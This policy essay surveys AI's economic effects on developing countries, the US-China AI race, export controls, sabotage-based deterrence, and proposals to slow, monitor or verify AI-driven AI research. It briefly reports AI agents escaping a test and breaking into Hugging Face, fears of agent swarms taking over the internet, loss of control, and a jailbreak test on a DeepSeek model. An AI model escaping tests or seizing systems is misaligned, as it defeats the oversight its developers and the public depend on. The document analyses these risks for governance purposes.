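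Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, calculates how much developing countries might lose by adopting AI late. In its example, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the robot would save $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000, it would add $48,000 to costs. The example ignores that workers in Seattle usually produce more. Poor countries also have less reliable electricity, higher interest rates and more physical work, which AI is slower to automate. Companies in Malawi would therefore start using the robot only after its price had fallen much further. By then, a company in Seattle could make the same goods just as cheaply and would have little reason to move production to Malawi.

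Latham-Proença, who developed the model, gives a formula for the delay:

delay = time in which machine costs halve × log₂(the poorer country's cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times higher in the poorer country, that country reaches the richer one's current ratio after about 3.3 halvings, or ten years. This figure is also based on Comin and Mestieri's data. Poor countries got the internet and mobile phones six to eight years after rich ones, and took longer to use them intensively.

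In the main scenario, AI takes over all remaining human tasks in rich countries within 15 years, and growth there rises from 2 to 18 per cent a year. Developing countries get the same boost of 16 percentage points ten years later. They therefore miss the equivalent of ten years of extra growth at the full rate:

income without the delay / income with it = *e*^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

The ratio depends heavily on how much work AI takes over and on the length of the delay. The model's equations give these values once the gap has stopped growing:

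| Remaining tasks that AI takes over | Growth in rich countries afterwards | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 75 per cent | 12.1 per cent | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 100 per cent | 18 per cent | 2.2 times | 5 times | 24.5 times |

Coefficient Giving estimates that in the main scenario, the 5.4 billion people in developing countries other than China would lose income worth about $1.2 quadrillion in today's terms. The world currently produces about $110 trillion a year.

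The loss to developing countries is relative to getting AI's benefits at once, and they would still be richer than without AI. In the model, their average income rises from $4,200 to about $108,000 after 25 years without the delay, $22,000 with it, and $7,800 if AI never speeds up growth. With the delay, people there end up nearly three times as rich as they would have been without AI, though far behind the rich countries.

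The 18 per cent growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which people eventually invest 56 per cent of national income, more than any large economy invests now. The model also leaves out trade, capital flows and ownership of AI, and assumes that every country eventually gets the full boost. That may be too optimistic, since some countries still lack reliable electricity more than a century after its invention. Latham-Proença calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet".

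Economists who don't assume full automation expect much smaller gaps. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. After ten years, AI would have made the country that gains most about 10 per cent richer and the one that gains least about 1 per cent richer. Countries that adopt AI slowly can still benefit from cheaper imports made with it. The OECD estimate doesn't cover most of the poorest countries, but Coefficient Giving cites an IMF scenario in which rapid adoption makes sub-Saharan Africa about 4 per cent richer over a decade.

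A ten-year delay may be too short even if AI is very powerful. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), an IMF working paper, measures how long countries have taken to leave the lowest group on several indicators. The cutoff for that group is the level that marked the bottom quarter of countries in 1975. Leaving it took an average of 16 years for capital per worker but 44 years for productivity, which is how well a country uses its workers and machines. Countries with below-median levels of education and skills took 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for the others. These figures don't prove that schooling caused the difference, and they describe the past rather than AI.

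Imam and Temple contrast two earlier technologies. Many tractors stood idle in sub-Saharan Africa because farmers lacked fuel, credit and repair shops. But mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who used them to find the best-paying market before landing their catch. AI could work like the phones where the main shortage is expert advice, such as in a clinic without a doctor. In a factory without reliable power, it would be more like the tractors. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) also concludes that AI's effect depends on what is holding a country back.

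Anyone can download an open model only months behind the best closed ones, so access to models is probably not the main problem at present. But running one for a whole economy takes chips and electricity that most poor countries don't have, so they would have to rent computing power abroad. The leading country could also restrict access. Davidson thinks the United States may control nearly all of the most powerful systems, and told Gultasli that other countries could come to need these systems for their security as much as they now need talented people.

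Countries that lose work to foreign AI can also lose tax revenue. Suppose a Kenyan company earns $8 million a year answering calls for British banks and pays $5 million of it in wages. If the banks replace it with an American AI for $1 million, they save $7 million and the American supplier earns $1 million. Kenya loses $8 million in exports and the taxes on the company's wages and profits, and its government can't tax an AI that runs in Virginia for customers in London.

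A government needs bargaining power to tax a foreign AI company, even when the company's customers are local. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and most poor countries have far less influence in Washington than Canada. Governments can more easily tax mines, power stations and data centres on their own land. That helps countries with minerals or cheap energy, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres, but does little for countries whose main advantage was cheap labour.

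## Should a leading state try to keep its lead?

People who argue for keeping a lead nearly always mean that the United States should stay ahead of China. They argue mainly that a lead keeps the most powerful AI away from an authoritarian government and gives the leading state time to make its own AI safe.

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a ruling party with obedient AI soldiers and police could stay in power forever. He prefers democracies partly because he doesn't know which values are right, and a free society can find and correct mistakes that such a dictatorship would make permanent.

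Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that a large lead gives a developer time to pause. In the middle of an intelligence explosion, a developer might want to stop for six months to check that it can still control its AI. With a two-year lead, it would still be 18 months ahead afterward, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and the United States would leave China's government alone and share the benefits.

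Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case and describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it doesn't, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap systems abroad. Anthropic expects a close race to lead companies to test models less before release and to make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

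Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, because the policies it recommends would hold back its competitors. Its choice of scenarios also favours those policies, because it leaves out those in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway, or the United States gets its two-year lead and uses it to go faster. The safety test is relevant to misuse by criminals, but it doesn't show which country would better control an AI much more capable than people.

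### Have the controls worked?

In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It can't do this alone, because the supply chain also runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Dutch and Japanese governments added their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, although their companies lose sales as a result. Anthropic still sees gaps in the rules on older machines and their maintenance.

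The controls seem to have left China short of chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies also say the shortage is one of their main problems. They would want more chips even without the controls, but their complaints are consistent with the production forecasts.

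Many chips reach China anyway. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also use chips without importing them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law allows this because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

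American policy hasn't consistently become stricter, either. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Anthropic calls the chip export controls "incredibly successful" and explains the small gap between American and Chinese models by smuggling, rented chips and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a large gap would count as evidence that the controls work and a small one would count as a reason to tighten them. Better evidence would come from comparing Chinese companies that lost access to chips with similar ones that didn't.

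The size of the lead Anthropic hopes for is also doubtful. It cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the assumptions used earlier for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, that advantage would give a lead of about 11 months. A 12-month lead would take about 14 times the compute, and a 24-month lead about 180 times. Anthropic also expects American methods to become better than China's, since more compute allows more experiments. If they were three times as efficient as China's, the lead would grow to about 16 months.

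Limits on distillation could matter nearly as much as chips. In the same calculation, ending distillation altogether would double the follower's delay. But companies can't easily end it, because their rivals open thousands of accounts under false identities. Anthropic wants Congress to declare the practice illegal and help American companies share information about it. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation in 2026, and the White House issued a memo on it, but neither makes it much easier to recognise a false account.

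Aschenbrenner considered better protection against the theft of model weights the most urgent step, but Anthropic's recommendations don't include it. Poor security could undo much of what chip controls achieve. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could break into American laboratories very easily. More than a year later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) still described security at most of them as "remarkably lax".

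### Would China respond by building its own chips?

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to develop what they can no longer buy. They also guarantee Huawei the business of customers who might otherwise have chosen Nvidia. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that China must master high-end chips and basic software and build AI on technology it controls.

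But China wanted this long before 2022. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic points out that the government's large chip programmes also began years before the controls and still haven't produced enough advanced chips. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that China could make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, at two to three times the American cost for the same performance, but so far it has struggled to make enough of them.

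Whether the controls are worth this risk depends largely on timing. If AI becomes decisive within two or three years, China won't have time to build an industry that matches Nvidia and its suppliers. If it takes fifteen years, the controls may have helped create a rival that no longer needs anything the United States could withhold.

The Chinese government objects to the aim of keeping a lead as well as the method. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their political system. It opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' progress, and using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. This is a diplomatic text from the country that the controls target, so it may not describe what China would do with a lead of its own. But it shows that Beijing regards the present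 policy as an attempt to keep it behind, which would make the deal that Aschenbrenner proposes offering later harder to believe.

A country can also want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China doesn't yet seem intent on such a race, and they warn the United States against provoking one. Aschenbrenner expected China to join as soon as it understood the stakes, and he advised the United States to prepare for that. If he is wrong, following his advice could provoke the race he expected.

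### Would the leader use its time for safety?

A lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. A government that has spent years telling voters it must win the race may find it hard to stop, and each month of extra speed will still look valuable. Rendall and colleagues expect the race to weaken safety practices and regulation. They also note that the United States may lose the race, or win it and then lose control of what it has built.

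Competition at home makes stopping harder. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic can stop for only two months before OpenAI catches up, even if the United States is two years ahead of China. The companies could use the rest of the two years only if they agreed to stop together or the government made them.

Close competition has the same drawback, though, and adds a foreign rival that American law cannot bind. A lead therefore allows caution but doesn't make it likely. The case for keeping a lead would be much stronger if the government announced beforehand how it would use the time and what results would make it stop.

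### A rival that expects to lose

If the policy works and China can see that it will fall permanently behind, it may decide to act while it still can. Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, because a country would have only a short time to disable its rival's data centres before the rival became too strong to attack.

His proposed deal is supposed to prevent this, but it requires China to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States was dominant. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. China would need to inspect the AI to believe that it had been trained this way, and Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself like this.

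Countries don't always attack when they fear losing an advantage. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test in October 1964 and decided against it. China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, as it could now. But the United States didn't expect a Chinese bomb to end American power, which is what a state might fear from a rival's superintelligence.

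### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of early attack could create stability. They expect rivals to sabotage a state that bids for dominance through AI, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack first, to stop its rival from finishing its AI.

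Rivals would begin with small attacks, such as hacking a training run, and escalate to physical sabotage or missile strikes only if the project continued. Each step would give the other side a warning and a chance to back down. States would also discuss which projects they considered intolerable and let each other inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

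The plan fails if states can't tell when to attack. Outsiders can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A country could also mistake a large commercial computing project for an attempt at superintelligence.

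Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid, and a spy agency recognises 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. If the state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones. The agency would also miss five real bids.

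Sabotage can also be hard to trace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where satellites can detect a launch and scientists can analyse the debris. With AI, it may become impossible to identify the attacker confidently. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right about the damage, but small attacks are also meant to warn the victim. A victim that mistakes an attack for a software fault won't notice the warning, and one that blames the wrong country may retaliate against that country.

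Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is a large number of AIs designing the next generation without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of such AI, objects that a country can approach this point in small steps. For example, Anthropic measures the share of its research that Claude leads. That share has been rising, but no particular percentage is an obvious reason to bomb a data centre. Full automation would be a clearer signal, but by then there might be only weeks left to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think it would take months or years to get from there to superintelligence.

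They also argue that a threat can deter other countries without specifying exactly what would trigger it. The United States hasn't said which cyber attacks on its power grid would lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. The comparison is only partly convincing, because attacking a power grid is a hostile act that a country can avoid, whereas AI companies will keep improving their models for ordinary commercial reasons. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Other countries could monitor that more easily, but everyone would have to give up many of the benefits of advanced AI.

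#### Would it stop at sabotage?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In simulation exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often used sabotage to slow each other's AI, but neither managed to stop the other. There were only a few exercises, and the players' assumptions shaped the results.

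Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor gives some support to this doubt. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. If sabotage only delays AI, a frightened rival has to keep repeating it or move on to more destructive attacks. Delaney's list of possible attacks ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the United States.

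Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers, and that clear steps and regular talks would reduce them. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing raises the risk of escalation, but they warn that deterrence works only if the main governments already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

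Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to work when the United States leads and China threatens sabotage:

| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless | 70 per cent |
| If so, its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60 per cent |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60 per cent |
| All three | about 25 per cent |

These are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that the steps affect one another. For example, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The estimate covers only whether sabotage would slow AI, not whether the delay would be worth the risk of war.

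Deterrence conflicts with the policy of keeping a lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lock down its laboratories, but MAIM works only if China can see into them and damage them. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security and support putting data centres in remote places, while people who want the United States to win should do the opposite and harden the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could treat such hardening as a serious escalation.

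In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that can survive its rival developing AGI first has less reason to race or attack. This strategy would help most if AI gives its owner a large but limited military advantage, and much less if superintelligence can defeat any defence prepared in advance.

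### Should a country start if its rival might?

In November 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analysed a simple version of this choice. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two players, which can be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. It also causes expected damage of *r* to both players, whoever starts it. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are:

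| | B starts | B doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | A: 1 − 2*r*, B: 1 − 2*r* | A: 1 − *r*, B: −*r* |
| A doesn't start | A: −*r*, B: 1 − *r* | A: 0, B: 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *r*. A should therefore start if *r* is below 1 and refrain if it is above 1. The same is true of B. Conitzer works through three values:

| *r* | Each player's payoff if both start | Best choice for each | Result |
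|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.5 | Start | Both gain |
| 3/4 | −0.5 | Start | Both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 | Don't start | Both get 0 |

Only the middle case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had started. An agreement would help in that case. At 3/2 the players don't need one, because starting harms a player even if the other has already started.

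However, a second process adds no danger if either all such processes end in catastrophe or none do. With an *r* of 3/2, both players then get −0.5 if both start and 0 if neither does. If only one starts, it gets −0.5 and the other gets −1.5. Each player should now do whatever it expects the other to do.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone. But if one neighbour lights candles anyway, the house is already in danger, and the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks AI companies could end up in this position because they have always pushed ahead and expect everyone to continue.

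The value of *r* depends on whether a player expects to keep control of its AI. Conitzer doesn't model this separately, but an example shows how much it matters. Suppose losing control would cost each player three times the benefit of starting, and nothing else could go wrong. When the damage adds up, the best choices are:

| Chance that the player who starts loses control | Best choice |
|---|---|
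| Below 1 in 6 | Both start and both gain |
| Between 1 in 6 and 1 in 3 | Both start and both lose |
| Above 1 in 3 | Neither starts |

Two governments may disagree about that chance. If one puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 50 per cent, only the first starts. The more confident government then decides for both, even if it is wrong.

The example leaves out the fear that a rival would use its AI to dominate. Suppose a player loses a further 1 if only its rival starts. With an *r* of 3/2 and damage that adds up, a player whose rival has started gets −2 by starting too and −2.5 by staying out. It should therefore start if it expects its rival to, although both would be better off if neither did. This fear makes sense only if the rival would keep control of its AI. If nobody could control it, losing the race to a dictatorship would be no worse than winning and then losing control.

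The players in Conitzer's game are equally advanced, so it can't show how a lead affects their choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice between racing and pausing, but includes the size of the lead. A country far enough ahead can pause and still stay ahead, while one that is behind is tempted to take risks to catch up. A larger lead could therefore make the leader more careful and its rival more reckless.

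## Can AI-driven AI research be slowed or supervised?

Two rivals who would both lose from a race can agree not to race, but only if each can tell whether the other is keeping the agreement. At present, outsiders can hardly tell how much of a company's research is done by AI. Proposals for slowing or supervising that research range from publishing a few figures to a worldwide ban on large training runs. The table starts with the mildest.

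| Proposal | Who has to act | What it limits | How others check | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | AI companies, or Congress by law | Nothing | Whistleblowers, outside tests | Public criticism, and penalties if a law sets them |
| Outside evaluators | AI companies, or Congress by law | Nothing directly | Evaluators watch the work from inside | Evaluators report it |
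| Waiting periods | AI companies, or Congress by law | Use of a new model to build its successors | Evaluators or a government agency | Nothing, unless a law sets penalties |
| Coordinated pacing | Several companies and their governments | The speed of AI progress | Evaluators, and monitoring of chips abroad | Mostly undecided |
| International halt | The United States and China, then other countries | Large training runs and some research | Chip counts, inspections, intelligence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

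### Publishing how much AI does

Sarma and colleagues name three things that companies don't report systematically: how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last would be the most informative, because AI can write nearly all the code while people still supply the important ideas.

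Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* They want companies to publish how often people review AI's work on each kind of task, and how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell. The second figure would reveal a part of the leader's advantage that tests of public models miss.

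They would keep most of this voluntary. The law would cover only risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models used internally. But neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

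Members of Congress have introduced bills that go further. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. The government would also need people who can understand these reports. Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to have at least $84 million a year and to post staff inside the companies.

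Companies may object that the figures would help their competitors. Fist and colleagues reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already, and that a company could tell only the government about a real breakthrough. Their reply is less convincing for a company's own results, the kind of information Anthropic redacted from METR's study.

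Companies could also write reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it takes seriously.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. If a company reported that people review every change AI makes to its training code, for example, evaluators with access to its records might find that the reviewers approve thousands of lines a minute.

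Evaluators could also look for a kind of tampering that Sarma and colleagues describe. AI systems that do research inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the company's future models. Tests of a finished model might not detect this, but someone who can inspect the training has a better chance of finding it.

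Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI followed. Six METR researchers have had nearly the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi thinks the companies are still giving evaluators less than they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

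Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, which can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only report what it finds, and a company that dislikes its reports can end the arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei therefore makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law. The government could also block models it considered unsafe after independent tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

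### Making new models wait

Anthropic has also begun to limit its own automated research. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to consider a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

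A wait makes little difference while companies need months to build each model. It matters much more if AI shortens that time, because no cycle can be shorter than the wait. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a company could build this many generations a year:

| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
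| 60 days | 6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 37 | 15 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 4 |

In practice the company would lose less time, because its staff and its older models could keep working. It might also avoid the rule by calling a big improvement an update to an old model, so a law would need to define "new model" carefully. Two weeks is also a short time for a safety check. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, although that study covered far more than one model.

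Anthropic has separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and make the model more likely to do what people intend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Holding back releases may prevent misuse, but it doesn't slow research, and it widens the gap between the AI that Anthropic can use and the AI available to everyone else.

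### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that many leading figures in American AI thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk going first.

That month, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI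 and Meta signed.

By September Amodei wanted to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company lets in embedded evaluators.
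2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The second step needs help from governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety.

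Deciding what should trigger a slowdown is harder. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government first work out which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to deploying existing AI. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, relies on testing models. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work, until they had suitable precautions. Companies would then have a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, unless outsiders ran the tests.

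In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, Axios' *First look* reported. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that would postpone superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance slowly and publish what they did. Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Such openness would make cheating harder and spread power more widely, but it would also give every country the latest methods, and a country that later left the agreement could use them to race.

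### A worldwide halt

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition with these rules for new training runs:

| Size of training run, in calculations | Rule |
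|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training models of a kind that was already common in 2025, though people could keep using existing ones. Countries would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify, but would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

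If a country broke the rules, the others would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project. The halt would last until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed on how to control superintelligence, which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement because they expect smaller ones to fail. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They admit that governments don't currently want such a treaty, and suggest starting with openness and measures to build trust.

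The draft is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but it may already be out of date. If METR is right about Anthropic, existing models may already be useful enough to keep advancing research even if nobody trained a larger one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI could already automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how companies train it, which would be much more intrusive.

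### How countries could check

Verification begins with hardware, because a large training run needs thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make.

1. **Counting chips.** Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and whistleblowers.
2. **Monitoring data centres.** Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Heavy electricity use could reveal a hidden data centre.
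3. **Checking workloads.** Inspectors would find out whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. They would need constant physical access at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the work.
4. **Inspecting sites.** Inspectors could demand to visit suspicious buildings. At approved training runs, they would check that developers used only permitted methods.

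The third step is hard even with access, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Ordinary training is easier to distinguish, since it requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a model that answers customers' questions can run on small, separate groups of chips.

The count also has to be nearly complete. Suppose a country has two million H100s and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the missing 20,000 could finish a run of 10²⁴ calculations in about 14 hours, while sixteen chips would need about two years.

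Much of the equipment for these checks doesn't exist yet. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to build prototypes and a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their help.

### Why better algorithms are harder to see

Algorithmic research is harder to supervise than large training runs, which use a lot of electricity for weeks or months. A better algorithm may be a few lines of code, tested on a small model, that its inventor can remember. Yet it can undermine any limit on the size of training runs. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in a little over four years a run of 10²² calculations will produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ does now. The smaller run would need no approval under the draft treaty, and 16 chips could finish it in about a week.

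Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might have no warning of the next such jump.

They would therefore watch the researchers too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. AI-driven research makes this much less useful. A company with capable AI agents needs fewer people who know what it is doing, and to someone monitoring the chips, an agent searching for a better algorithm looks like a customer's agent writing software. The agents leave records that an embedded evaluator could search, but a foreign inspector would have to trust that the company hadn't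 hidden any.

### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce these promises in court, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

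Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass a law on AI development, but Trump could veto it.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The American government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place.

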